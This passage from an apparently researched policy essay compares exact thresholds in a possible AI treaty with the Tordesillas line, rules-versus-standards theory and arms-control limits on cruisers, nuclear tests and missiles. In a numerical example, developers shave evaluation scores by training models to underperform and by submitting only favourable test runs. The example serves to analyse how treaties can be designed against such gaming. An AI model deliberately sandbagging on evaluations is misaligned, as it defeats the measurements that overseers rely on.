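The crowns settled the matter with money. Charles was always short of funds for his European wars, and he had married the Portuguese king's sister in 1526, as Princeton University Library notes in its account of the treaty. Carlos Madrid, in *Treaty of Zaragoza*, reports that Portugal's John III first offered 200,000 ducats and Charles first asked for 1,000,000. In April 1529 they agreed on 350,000. John paid for islands that modern measurements place on his side of the line, but nobody could have proved that in 1529, and the payment secured the clove trade against a rival.

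Charles sold his claim without admitting that it was invalid. He could cancel the sale at any time by returning the money, and John could call for a new panel of experts at any time. If the panel found for Portugal, Charles had four years to refund the price.

The negotiators at Zaragoza also drew a second line, in the Pacific, and avoided several of the faults of 1494. They put it 297½ leagues east of the Moluccas and stated the conversion rate, 17½ leagues to a degree, which makes the distance exactly 17 degrees on the equator. They also named two islands on the line. If one of them, Las Velas, belongs to the Marianas, as later maps suggest, the distance was right to within about half a degree.

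Experts from both sides were to copy the line onto two identical charts, based on the official one in Seville, for both kings to sign and seal. The treaty would treat the Moluccas as lying where the charts showed them, even if "in truth" they lay somewhere else. The parties could therefore apply the treaty without solving the problem of longitude, because they only had to agree on a position, even a wrong one. The line was also far enough from the islands that an error of a few degrees would not put them on the wrong side.

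They also made rules for cheating and accidents. If spices of uncertain origin turned up in a port of either kingdom, officials had to hold them in the name of both kings until a joint expedition established where they came from. A Spanish crew that crossed the line on purpose faced punishment as pirates, but one that crossed in a storm or by mistake would go unpunished if it left once it could.

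### Settlement across the lines

Spain soon ignored the new line. The Philippines lie well to the west of it, on Portugal's side, but by 1542 Charles had decided to colonise them. He judged that Portugal would not object, since the islands had no spices. The first expeditions failed to found a settlement, but Miguel López de Legazpi set up a trading post at Cebu in 1565 and founded Manila in 1571.

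Portuguese settlers in South America also moved far beyond any version of the Tordesillas line, and Spain did little to stop them. From 1580 to 1640 both kingdoms had the same king, which left even less reason to police the border. Brazil now reaches 74° W, about 25 degrees further west than the most generous estimate of the line.

In the 1750 Treaty of Madrid, Spain and Portugal declared the line void. Portugal kept the Amazon basin and Spain kept the Philippines, so each accepted the other's encroachment across the line. Portugal also gave up Colonia del Sacramento, its outpost on the River Plate, in exchange for the land of seven Spanish missions. The two crowns cancelled the treaty in 1761, then restored most of its borders at San Ildefonso in 1777, except that Spain now kept both Sacramento and the missions. Both times the negotiators did not return to measuring leagues, and relied largely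 on rivers and mountains, which people on the spot could see, and on who already held the land.

The line of 1494 partly worked. Castile and Portugal had fought a war in the 1470s and seemed close to another in 1493. After Tordesillas they avoided a general war over their overseas claims for decades, although their crews fought in the Moluccas in the 1520s. Portugal had secured its route round Africa to India, and Castile the lands Columbus had found. Most of what each wanted lay far from the line, so neither had much reason to find out exactly where it ran.

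Having a number probably did little to make the Tordesillas line last, because the pope's line had a number too. Alexander's line, at 100 leagues, and the Tordesillas line, at 370, were about equally hard to locate at sea, but John rejected the first within months and his successors lived with the second for two and a half centuries. The clearest difference is that John had bargained for the second line and got something from it. Royal marriages also helped to keep the peace, and they would have done so under a vaguer agreement.

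### What one case can show

This single case shows that two governments can agree on a precise-looking number and leave it unmeasured for thirty years without great harm, until something valuable is found where the number is in doubt. It does not show whether a vaguer rule would have done worse. Bourne describes an understanding that the first to arrive kept what it found, which would have given Portugal a strong claim to the Moluccas from 1512. The crowns might still have quarrelled over what "arrive" meant, but they would not have needed to know the islands' longitude.

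The comparison with AI is weakest where it assumes that the thing being measured stays the same. The Moluccas were in the same place in 1529 as in 1494, and methods of finding longitude were slowly improving, so a dispute that nobody could settle in one century was easy to settle in a later one. Ferdinand and Isabella could safely put off the joint voyage until someone found land near the line. With AI, a fixed limit on compute goes out of date while the parties wait. If governments wait until a model is near the limit to agree on how to measure it, the developer may release the model before they agree.

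The line of 1494 also gave each side something to own, so a king who was unsure of the border could still prosper by settling his own side of it. A limit on AI capability mostly takes something away from everyone it binds, and each party benefits because the others stop too. If a government is unsure whether its rival is over the limit, it has a strong reason to go over it as well. Doubt about where the line is will therefore likely do more damage in an AI treaty than it did in the Atlantic.

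Tordesillas also had only two parties, crowns whose families married each other. An AI treaty would have to bind several governments and, through them, competing companies, and each extra party brings its own preferred measure. Some of those outside the treaty might never accept it. Francis I of France demanded to see the clause in Adam's will that shut him out of the new lands. England and the Netherlands did not recognise the division either, and in 1605 the Dutch, who had signed none of the agreements, began to seize the Moluccas, for which Portugal had paid 350,000 ducats. World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* points out that the negotiators gave no thought to the peoples who lived on the land or to their borders. In the 1750s Guaraní communities fought Spanish and Portuguese troops rather than leave the seven missions that the Treaty of Madrid had transferred.

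## Theory: when a rule should be exact and when it should leave room for judgement

The Treaty of Tordesillas contained an exact number, 370 leagues, and an undefined word, "found", and by 1524 Spain and Portugal were quarrelling over both. Legal theorists would call the number a rule and the word something closer to a standard. When lawmakers write a rule, such as "do not drive faster than 50 miles an hour", they decide in advance what to forbid. With a standard, such as "do not drive recklessly", they leave much of that decision to whoever judges the case afterwards. An exact cut-off in an AI treaty would be a rule, and a duty that applied to "the most advanced systems" would be a standard.

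### Deciding early or late

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice mainly as a question of when to gather information. A good rule is expensive to write because lawmakers have to study the problem first. A standard costs less to write, but everyone who wants to obey it must work out what it requires, often by paying a lawyer, and a court must do the same work again for each case that reaches it.

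In a stripped-down version, the law costs $F$ to write as a rule and $f$ as a standard, and each case costs $a$ to decide under the rule and $b$ under the standard. Over $n$ similar cases the rule is cheaper when

$$n > \frac{F-f}{b-a}$$

If an exact rule costs 10 million dollars more to write than a standard that leaves room for judgement, and saves 50,000 dollars a case, it pays for itself after 200 cases. Speed limits easily recover their extra cost because the police deal with millions of similar drivers. It is less clear that an exact rule for frontier AI models would. Only a few companies train them, and training methods keep changing, so what lawmakers learn about one generation may be of little use for the next. On cost alone, the theory tends to favour a standard for AI.

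But the formula leaves out how people behave before anyone judges them. Kaplow argues that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided only after they have acted. With AI, that delay could do serious harm. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, and a court decides a year later that the treaty covered it, nobody can recall the copies. The formula also assumes that someone is available to decide each case at cost $b$, but there is often no such person for disputes between governments.

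A rule is over-inclusive if it catches cases that the lawmakers did not want to catch, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that they did want to catch. A speed limit of 50 catches a careful driver on an empty road at dawn and misses one doing 45 in thick fog. The limit on pretraining loss that would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3 is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

Kaplow's analysis suggests caution about the claim that standards are more accurate than rules, because people usually compare a simple rule with a sophisticated standard. How many details a law takes into account is separate from whether those details are settled in advance or later. A treaty could combine a compute cut-off with a test score and a list of exceptions, and still leave very little to later judgement. An official who applies the standard "the most advanced systems" by looking only at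 the size of a model will make the same mistakes as a crude rule, and developers will have less warning.

### Open texture and arbitrary numbers

Some philosophers of law doubt that anyone could write a perfect rule, however hard they tried. In "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Cars and buses are plainly vehicles, but roller skates are doubtful. Hart says that general words have an "open texture", meaning that they have clear cases but also borderline ones on which competent speakers can disagree.

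Hart's argument also applies to numerical limits, even though 101 is more than 100 whatever anybody thinks, because it concerns lawmakers' aims as well as their words. Lawmakers do not know what the future will bring, so they have not fully decided what they want. Those who banned vehicles to keep the park quiet were thinking of cars, and never considered how much quiet to give up for a child's fun in an electric toy car. Someone has to decide that when the child turns up. A more rigid definition would have settled the question in advance, "in the dark", as Hart puts it. The two crowns did something like this in 1494, when they drew a line without having thought about the far side of the world.

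The words that define a numerical limit have an open texture too. If a treaty limits training compute, it may be unclear whether the total includes the operations another model used to write the training data, or those used to train someone else's finished model that the developer started from. Drafters can settle the questions they foresee, but developers will raise others.

Timothy Endicott's *Law and Language*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses a case like Hart's that English courts heard in 1951. It was an offence to use a vehicle without pneumatic tyres on a road. Lawrence Burr fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and towed it behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed because the law was meant partly to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels damage. The courts differed over how far to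 follow the law's purpose when Burr could fairly say that it had given him no clear warning, although both knew what "vehicle" means.

The vague word "vehicle" let the appeal court follow the law's purpose. If the law had listed cars, lorries and trailers by name, it probably would not have covered Burr's chicken coop. An AI treaty may face a similar unlisted case, such as a developer who connects fifty models, each below the limit, into a system more capable than any of them.

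Hart thinks rules work well where one easily identified feature matters so much that other circumstances rarely change our view of it, so he doesn't conclude that standards are better in general. Killing a person is his crudest example, because the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and fairly simple to state. Training compute is an imperfect proxy for danger and doesn't outweigh other circumstances in this way. If drafters could find a feature of AI systems that nearly always meant danger, Hart's argument would support a fixed rule about it.

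Any number is also somewhat arbitrary near the line. Nobody believes that a model becomes dangerous when its training run grows from 0.99 × 10^26 to 1.01 × 10^26 operations. Sometimes this hardly matters. Hart notes that a country can choose either side of the road to drive on, so long as everyone can tell which. A fixed number, even an arbitrary one, can also protect people from arbitrary decisions by officials. Endicott gives the example of Britain's value-added tax, which Parliament set at 20 per cent. Another figure might have done as well, but because Parliament chose one, a tax collector cannot pick a different rate for each shop.

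Endicott has also argued that vague law is sometimes better than precise law, for instance where courts are well placed to work out the details, or where some uncertainty makes people take more care. Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, makes a related case for standards, starting from an Ohio law that required drivers to keep to a "reasonable" speed. A driver can follow that law by thinking about the rain, the traffic and the school round the corner. Waldron holds that such a law respects people's ability to reason as much as a fixed limit does. An AI lab with a duty of reasonable care might spot a danger that the drafters had not foreseen.

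The drawback is that the driver and the police officer may disagree about what is "reasonable". Waldron (2016), in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, accepts this and concludes that such words work best where there is substantial reason to expect the two to agree, and worst where there is good reason not to expect agreement. The second condition seems to apply to rival governments with competing AI industries.

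### Agreements without a court

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, compare international agreements by how firmly they bind the parties, how precise they are, and how much power they delegate to outsiders, such as a court, to interpret and apply them. An agreement can score high on one of these and low on another. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community banned price-fixing by name, but it also banned agreements that distort competition, a very vague standard. This worked because the members had also created a court and a commission, which gradually gave the words a detailed meaning. The United States and the Soviet Union instead wrote precise limits into their arms-control treaties and delegated very little.

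Most areas of international relations have no court, or one that governments seldom use. Abbott and colleagues point out that in these areas, the governments that vague terms are supposed to restrain usually decide what the terms mean. Suppose two governments promise to warn each other before training a "dangerously capable" system. One of them trains a very strong model without warning the other, arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. The other objects, but nobody has the authority to settle the dispute. The first government may sincerely believe its own argument. Endicott observes that both sides in a legal dispute often become convinced that no reasonable person could disagree with them, and that this is why every legal system has tribunals. If the second government expects such a dispute, it has little reason to hold back its own labs.

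An exact number stops parties from claiming that a rule was unclear, but someone still has to judge whether the rule has been broken. The experts of 1524 had a number but no agreed way to measure it, and they split by nationality. A compute limit that only the developer can check would leave governments in much the same position.

A precise rule is not always stricter than a vague one, either. In an example that Abbott and colleagues credit to the legal philosopher Fred Schauer, drivers normally do 50 miles an hour and understand "slowly" to mean ten less than usual. A rule to "drive slowly" brings them down to 40, while a limit of 55 changes nothing. Governments could easily agree on an AI limit that also changes nothing, because it is set well above anything their companies plan to build.

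Abbott and colleagues think that vagueness in treaties is generally deliberate and seldom the result of bad drafting. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that softer agreements, including less precise ones, are easier to reach and help governments cope with uncertainty. Two governments can sign the same vague phrase while hoping for different things from it. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the parties promised to negotiate "in good faith" on nuclear disarmament, without saying when they had to finish. The "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi agreed on in Shenzhen may have been acceptable to both for the same reason.

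A vague agreement can also be a first step. In 1985 governments accepted general duties to protect the ozone layer, and two years later they added precise ones in the Montreal Protocol. This doesn't always happen. Abbott and colleagues cite the whaling rules as a case where the degree of legalization stayed about the same. The ozone example is a fair reason to begin with vague terms on AI if the parties can safely wait for exact ones.

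Governments may want exact terms partly to keep power away from an international body. In 1998 the United States asked for precise definitions of every crime within the planned International Criminal Court's jurisdiction, because it wanted to avoid delegating broad authority. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes more generally that precision may go with a low level of delegation.

An exact cut-off for AI soon goes out of date if nobody is allowed to change it. Hart describes a technique that could help, in which a legislature sets a very general standard, such as a "safe system" of work, and gives a specialist agency the job of turning it into detailed rules. The legislature can withhold penalties until those rules exist. An AI treaty designed this way would have a vague aim, an exact cut-off at any given time and a body with the power to move it. But governments would have to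 trust that body, and some of them will have asked for numbers because they don't trust it.

### Lines that stand out

When nobody can enforce an agreement, a line may still hold if each side expects the other to stop there. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Economists call such a choice a focal point. It stands out, so each person expects the other to think of it.

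Schelling applied the idea to limits in war, contrasting "no nuclears" with "some" in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*. If a country may use ten nuclear weapons, it is hard to explain why it may not use eleven, or a hundred. If it may bomb airfields, it is hard to explain why it may not bomb bridges. National borders stand out in a way that most distances do not, and so do the rivers and mountains that Spain and Portugal fell back on in 1750.

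No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Schelling credits a growing taboo, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines*. In 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told colleagues that they had to get rid of the taboo somehow, but they failed. Fear of retaliation presumably explains part of the restraint, so it is hard to say how much came from the clarity of the line against nuclear use.

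AI capability comes in degrees and offers few obvious places to draw a line. Nothing special happens at 10^26 operations, which is a round number only because people count in tens. But lawmakers in California and New York already use that number, which gives it some prominence, and negotiators who can agree on nothing else might settle on it. It could still be far from the point where danger begins. The line of 1494 had some prominence too, because a point roughly halfway to Columbus's islands was an obvious compromise.

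Differences of degree also invite what Schelling calls salami tactics, in which someone wears down a limit in steps too small to fight over. The blog Athenarium quotes his example of a child who must not go in the water. The child sits on the bank and dips his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and the parent never has a good moment to object. A government could wear down a vague limit on AI in the same way for years. An exact limit at least defines when a breach occurs, though a rival may decide that a one per cent excess is not worth a crisis.

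### How people respond to being measured

Developers who expect a measurement can change their plans before it takes place. The standard economic account is Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, in which an employer cares about several tasks but can measure only some of them. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, gives them a reason to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 one teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her pupils the answers.

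In the model, a worker chooses how much effort $t_1, \dots, t_n$ to put into each task. The employer sees only a set of signals $x = \mu(t) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random error, and pays the wage

$$w = \alpha^{T}x + \beta$$

which is a fixed sum $\beta$ plus a reward $\alpha$ for each signal. In the main version, the worker's costs depend only on total effort, so a bigger reward for one task draws effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be. Sometimes the best reward is zero, and the employer should pay a fixed wage even with a good measure to hand.

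Developers under an AI limit want to keep the measured number low rather than high, but they have the same reason to shift their effort. If a treaty limits only pretraining compute, they will work harder on reinforcement learning, data quality and anything else that raises capability without using more pretraining compute. By the same reasoning, the less closely the number tracks danger, the milder the consequences of crossing the cut-off should be. A cut-off that triggers a report or an inspection gives developers less reason to game it than one that triggers a ban.

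Goodhart's law is a similar claim about statistics. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down when the authorities try to use it for control. Compute may predict capability fairly well while developers have no legal reason to limit it, and less well once a treaty gives them one. Evidence from before a treaty is therefore likely to overstate how well a measure will work under it.

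Goodhart's law does not make every target worthless, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. How much damage gaming does depends on how easily people can change the number without changing what it is meant to measure. An angler who squeezes a fish's tail can add a few millimetres to its length but not ten centimetres, so a rule about length still works. Researchers can measure the size of the effect, as they have for firms just below regulatory cut-offs.

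Tax law is full of exact thresholds, and taxpayers have long arranged their affairs around them. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to escape tax in a way that defeats the aim of the law. Britain's version, from 2013, applies only if nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable thing to do, and officials must consult an independent panel before they apply it. An AI treaty could similarly count two training runs as one if a developer split the work to stay under the limit.

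A clause like this backs up an exact number with a vague standard. Most developers could simply go by the number, and the clause would matter only to those with unusual arrangements near the threshold. But someone would have to decide what a developer's purpose was. Tax authorities can take that question to a court. Under a treaty with no court, each government would decide whether its own companies had cheated. A narrower clause that added up the compute for all "related" models would require less judgement, but it would lead to disputes over which models count as related.

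Developers can game rules that rely on judgement as well as those that set numerical limits. If officials judge a system by its overall danger, the developer can withhold unfavourable test results or exaggerate the cost of complying, and its lawyers can argue about what "danger" means.

### Why error and gaming call for a margin

Suppose a test gives each AI system a score, and danger begins at a true score of 100. The test has a random error with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of results fall within 10 points of the truth. A treaty covers any system that scores at least $c$ on the test. If the errors follow a normal curve, a system with true score $s$, whose developer has shaved $g$ points off the result, escapes with probability

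$$P(\text{missed}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c - s + g}{10}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its mean.

If the cut-off is set at 100, where the danger begins, the test will miss half of the systems with a true score of exactly 100, because it is as likely to come out low as high. To miss only about 5% of them, the drafters have to lower the cut-off to 84. They then catch about 18% of harmless systems with a true score of 75, almost none of which would be caught by a cut-off at 100.

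If developers lower a model's score by 5 points, perhaps by training it to do badly on certain kinds of question, the misses at a cut-off of 84 rise from about 5% to about 14%. The table gives this case and some others, including a test with half the error.

| Cut-off | Standard deviation of the error | Missed at 100 | Missed at 100 after shaving 5 points | Harmless systems caught at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
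| 100 | 10 | 50% | 69% | 0.6% |
| 84 | 10 | 5% | 14% | 18% |
| 79 | 10 | 2% | 5% | 34% |
| 92 | 5 | 5% | 27% | 0.03% |
| 87 | 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 0.8% |

The drafters can offset the shaving by lowering the cut-off another 5 points, to 79. If every developer shaved 5 points, including those with harmless systems, this would restore exactly the results that 84 gave before. The 34% in the table applies to harmless systems whose developers did not shave. The wider margin therefore hurts honest developers most, which gives them a reason to start shaving too.

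A more accurate test helps more than a wider margin. If the test's error is halved, a cut-off of 87 misses 5% of dangerous systems even after shaving, and catches fewer than 1% of harmless ones. Drafters could waste this improvement by raising the cut-off to 92 in response. Shaving 5 points off a score would then raise the misses from 5% to 27%, since 5 points is now a whole standard deviation.

Developers can exploit the test's error without changing the model. With the original test and a cut-off of 84, a developer who tests a system with a true score of 100 five times and submits only the lowest result will pass about 25% of the time, if the errors are independent. If the treaty requires the average of all five results, the standard deviation drops to about 4.5, so the extra tests give inspectors a more accurate score.

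The right margin also depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose there are as many systems at 75 as at 100, none anywhere else, and no gaming. The cut-off with the lowest expected cost is then

$$c^* = 87.5 - 4\ln R$$

where $R$ is the cost of missing a dangerous system divided by the cost of catching a harmless one. A cut-off of 84 is best if a miss is about 2.4 times as costly. If a miss is a hundred times as costly, the best cut-off is about 69, which catches 72% of the harmless systems. Few governments would accept that if the treaty banned every system it caught. They might accept it if the developer only had to file a report and let inspectors run more tests, because a false alarm would then cost little. A treaty could reasonably have a low cut-off for light duties and a higher one for severe duties.

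Spain and Portugal left such a margin at Zaragoza in 1529, when they put their second line 17 degrees from the Moluccas. Both could accept it because the sea in between held little that either wanted. In AI, the systems just below a limit may be among the most valuable on the market, so a wide margin would meet much more resistance.

The figures in the example are invented, and real ones could change the advice. If the standard deviation were 30, the drafters would need a cut-off of 52 to miss only 5% of the systems at 100, and would catch 78% of those at 75. The test would then separate the two groups so poorly that a panel of experts might do better, even with vague instructions. That depends on how experts from rival countries behave when their governments have a stake in the answer, which theory cannot establish. It also cannot establish how often governments exploit vague treaty terms,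 or how long they comply with exact terms that hurt them.

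## Arms-control treaties with numerical limits

Governments have set exact limits in arms control for about a century, including limits on the weight of warships, the force of nuclear tests, the range of missiles and the enrichment of uranium. They have banned biological and chemical weapons in broader terms. None of these weapons is much like an AI model, but the treaties with numerical limits show how rival governments behave after agreeing on a number.

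### Cruisers of 10,000 tons

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race in battleships. They listed by name the large warships each navy could keep and capped the total tonnage. They set no total for smaller warships and agreed only that none could exceed 10,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre.

A ship's weight depends on what is aboard, so a limit in tons means little without an agreed way of weighing, as the blog Naval Gazing (2018) points out. The Washington Naval Treaty defined a "standard displacement", which included the crew, guns, ammunition and stores but not fuel or spare water for the boilers, and it fixed the ton at 2,240 pounds. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, in Foreign Relations of the United States (1922), has no inspection clause. Governments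 had to tell one another the tonnage and main dimensions of new battleships and aircraft carriers. Rivals could photograph a ship and count its guns, but they could not weigh it to check the reported tonnage.

Most cruisers of the time were well under 10,000 tons. The limit was that high partly because Britain had just built a few cruisers close to that size and wanted to keep them. Within a few years the maximum had become the normal size, as all five navies were building 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns.

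Some of these ships were heavier than their owners declared. Japan's Myōkō class was about a tenth over the limit, and Italy's Zara class was heavier still. British dockyard staff could see that one of the Italian ships was overweight when it put in at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. Some of the excess was accidental, because designers could not predict a ship's weight exactly. The *Pensacola*, the first American cruiser built under the treaty, was roughly 900 tons below the limit. The limit therefore constrained the United States more than Japan or Italy, though an extra thousand tons on a cruiser did not change the balance of power.

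The treaty's wording also let navies get around its limits. The negotiators had defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller ones did not count towards a navy's carrier total. Japan designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons to take advantage of this. The United States had permission to turn two unfinished battlecruisers into carriers of 33,000 tons each. It made them about 3,000 tons heavier, relying on a clause that let navies add that much protection when they rebuilt existing ships.

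The parties fixed some of this in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. They redefined a carrier as a ship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement" (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, text on the naval history site NavWeaps). The United States, Britain and Japan also capped their total cruiser tonnage, with separate limits for ships with guns above and below 6.1 inches. France and Italy did not join that part.

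Designers soon exploited the limits of the new categories. Japan built the Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns in turrets that it could later replace with 8-inch ones, and did so after the treaty lapsed. The London treaty exempted most ships under 600 tons, so Japan crowded heavy weapons onto torpedo boats of about that size. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934, and most of the crew died. By 1936 negotiators needed four measures to define a "minor war vessel" in another naval treaty: tonnage, gun calibre, torpedoes and a top speed of twenty knots (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*).

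The system ended because Japan wanted equality with the American and British navies. It gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later. A better definition of a cruiser would not have kept Japan in. Until then, the limits on battleships had worked fairly well. The parties scrapped dozens of large ships and built very few new ones for over a decade. Battleships were enormous and took years to build, and the treaty listed them by name, which left much less room for argument than a rule about the weight of cruisers.

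### Nuclear tests of 150 kilotons

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground tests of nuclear weapons to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Nixon's arms-control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Van der Vink and Paine think the Americans settled on 150 mostly because it would do little harm to the US weapons programme. In Timerbaev's *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), a Soviet negotiator recalls that his delegation left the figure to the two leaders and expected something like 100, 200 or 300.

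The limit still ruled out tests of a size that both countries had been conducting. Ifft, deputy head of the American delegation, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the Soviet Union conducted at least 24 tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976, and the United States at least 13. Some of those tests were a response to the treaty, however. The limit did not apply until April 1976, and van der Vink and Paine report that the United States used the time before then to test new warheads at two to seven times the threshold. Alexander VI had prevented this kind of race in 1493 by using a past date to decide which lands counted as existing Christian possessions. If an AI treaty gave two years' notice of a compute limit, developers would have a strong reason to start their largest training runs immediately.

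Neither country let the other measure tests on site, so each had to judge the force of an explosion from seismic waves thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists convert the size of the waves, $m$, into the yield in kilotons, $q$, with a formula of the form

$$m = A + B\log q + \text{correction}$$

They find $A$ and $B$ from past explosions of known size. The Americans had found their values mostly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, sits on cold, hard rock that transmits the energy well, so the same bomb looks bigger there. The correction term is supposed to allow for this difference. The importance of the difference had been clear since 1965, when American scientists applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska and got 300 kilotons.

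In 1977 a scientific panel advising the US Air Force accepted that estimates of Soviet test yields needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it wanted to be sure of not underestimating the tests. As a result, legal tests near the limit could look like violations, and through most of the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, traced the accusations to this failure to allow properly for geology. British seismologists had been getting lower figures all along, and Ifft says that experts eventually accepted theirs as more accurate.

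Even with the right correction, the estimates had random error. American officials described them as accurate to within "a factor of two", meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining independent kinds of seismic wave would have reduced the factor to about 1.5, and calibrating the Soviet site with explosions of known size could have reduced it to 1.3. If the logarithm of the estimate follows a normal curve, the chance that a single test appears legal is as follows.

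| True yield | Factor of 2 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 175 kilotons | 33% | 23% | 12% |
| 200 kilotons | 21% | 8% | 2% |
| 300 kilotons | 2.5% | 0.04% | almost nil |

Even with good instruments, half of all tests at exactly the limit will look illegal (top row), which explains much of the quarrel. The other rows are more reassuring. Even with a factor-of-two uncertainty, a country that conducted three tests at 200 kilotons would have less than a 1% chance of all three appearing legal, so it could not rely on random error to hide a programme of large tests.

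The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, drew much the same conclusion in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central yield estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, and so did about as many American tests. Both patterns were consistent with compliance. Ifft wrote about two decades later that he still did not know whether the Soviet Union had ever exceeded the limit, and that he was not sure how often the United States had accidentally done so.

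The negotiators had foreseen accidents, and at the Soviet side's suggestion the two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations but could lead to consultations. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* has the full wording. Even if all ten of the suspect Soviet tests had been over the limit, that would have been fewer than one a year. But some officials believed that one had reached 300 kilotons, which was too far over the limit to count as slight. The tolerance clause could not settle such a dispute, because applying it required measuring the breach, and the two sides disagreed about the measurement. It also depended on whether the breach was intended, which seismometers cannot detect. Assessing compliance with an exact limit therefore still required a good deal of judgement, and American analysts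 wrote a *Decision framework for evaluating compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, in which a government would weigh the uncertainty of the data against the significance of a possible violation.

The treaty also provided a way to correct most of the bias, but it came too late to prevent the accusations. Each side had promised to give the other the true yields of some past tests and the geology of its test sites. This exchange was due only on ratification, however, and the US Senate would not ratify the treaty, partly because it thought the yield estimates were too uncertain. The two countries did not exchange the data until June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect, according to van der Vink and Paine. Governments negotiating over AI could avoid this problem by calibrating their measurements before they sign, for instance by having both sides run the same tests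 on the same model.

A joint experiment in 1988 helped to end the deadlock. The Americans favoured a method in which the shock wave crushes a cable in a nearby hole, and they invited Soviet scientists to watch it at a test in Nevada. The cable gave readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation, while distant Soviet seismometers gave 140. The State Department said the test was within the limit, and the Soviet government did not pursue the matter. In 1990 the two governments adopted a new protocol that provided for measurements near the explosion for tests planned above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection for those above 35. The Senate then consented, and the treaty came into force in December 1990. The Soviets monitored two American tests under it before testing stopped.

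Van der Vink and Paine argue that the uncertainty was largely a pretext, because officials who opposed a complete ban on testing were glad to spend years on the details of a partial one. Both writers had a stake in the dispute, since Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which wanted a complete ban. But they also quote a former Pentagon official who described the same strategy soon after leaving office. People who want a treaty to fail can use uncertain measurements against it, even if the uncertainty isn't why they oppose it.

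The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as putting out fires at oil wells, and nobody could tell from outside whether an explosion was peaceful. The negotiators therefore classified explosions by location, which seismometers could determine, rather than by purpose. The two countries declared their weapons test sites. Explosions inside those sites counted as weapons tests, and all others counted as peaceful and fell under a companion treaty with its own inspections. That treaty allowed groups of explosions totalling up to 1,500 kilotons, provided that no single explosion exceeded 150.

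A lower limit does not necessarily make compliance easier to judge. Russia and the United States later stopped explosive testing altogether, and the American standard is now "zero yield", which rules out even a tiny self-sustaining nuclear reaction. That limit is exact, but reactions that small are very hard to detect from abroad. The State Department reported in 2022 that some Russian activities had failed to meet the standard, in a passage quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank.

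### Missiles with a range of 500 kilometres

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They named the existing types, such as the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20, so they did not have to argue about the ranges of those missiles. They destroyed more than 2,600 missiles, with inspectors from the other side present.

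The treaty text published by the Reagan Library (1987) defines the range of new missiles in two ways. The range of a ballistic missile, which coasts for most of its flight, is the greatest distance to which its owner has tested it. The range of a cruise missile, which flies more like an aircraft, is the distance it could cover before running out of fuel. The rule for ballistic missiles is easier to check because it depends on past tests, but it is also easier to game. In 2012 Russia tested its RS-26 ballistic missile at about 5,800 kilometres, which put it just outside the banned range, and later flew it to only about 2,000. An AI treaty would also have to choose whether to define a model's capability by what it has done in tests or by what it could do if someone tried harder.

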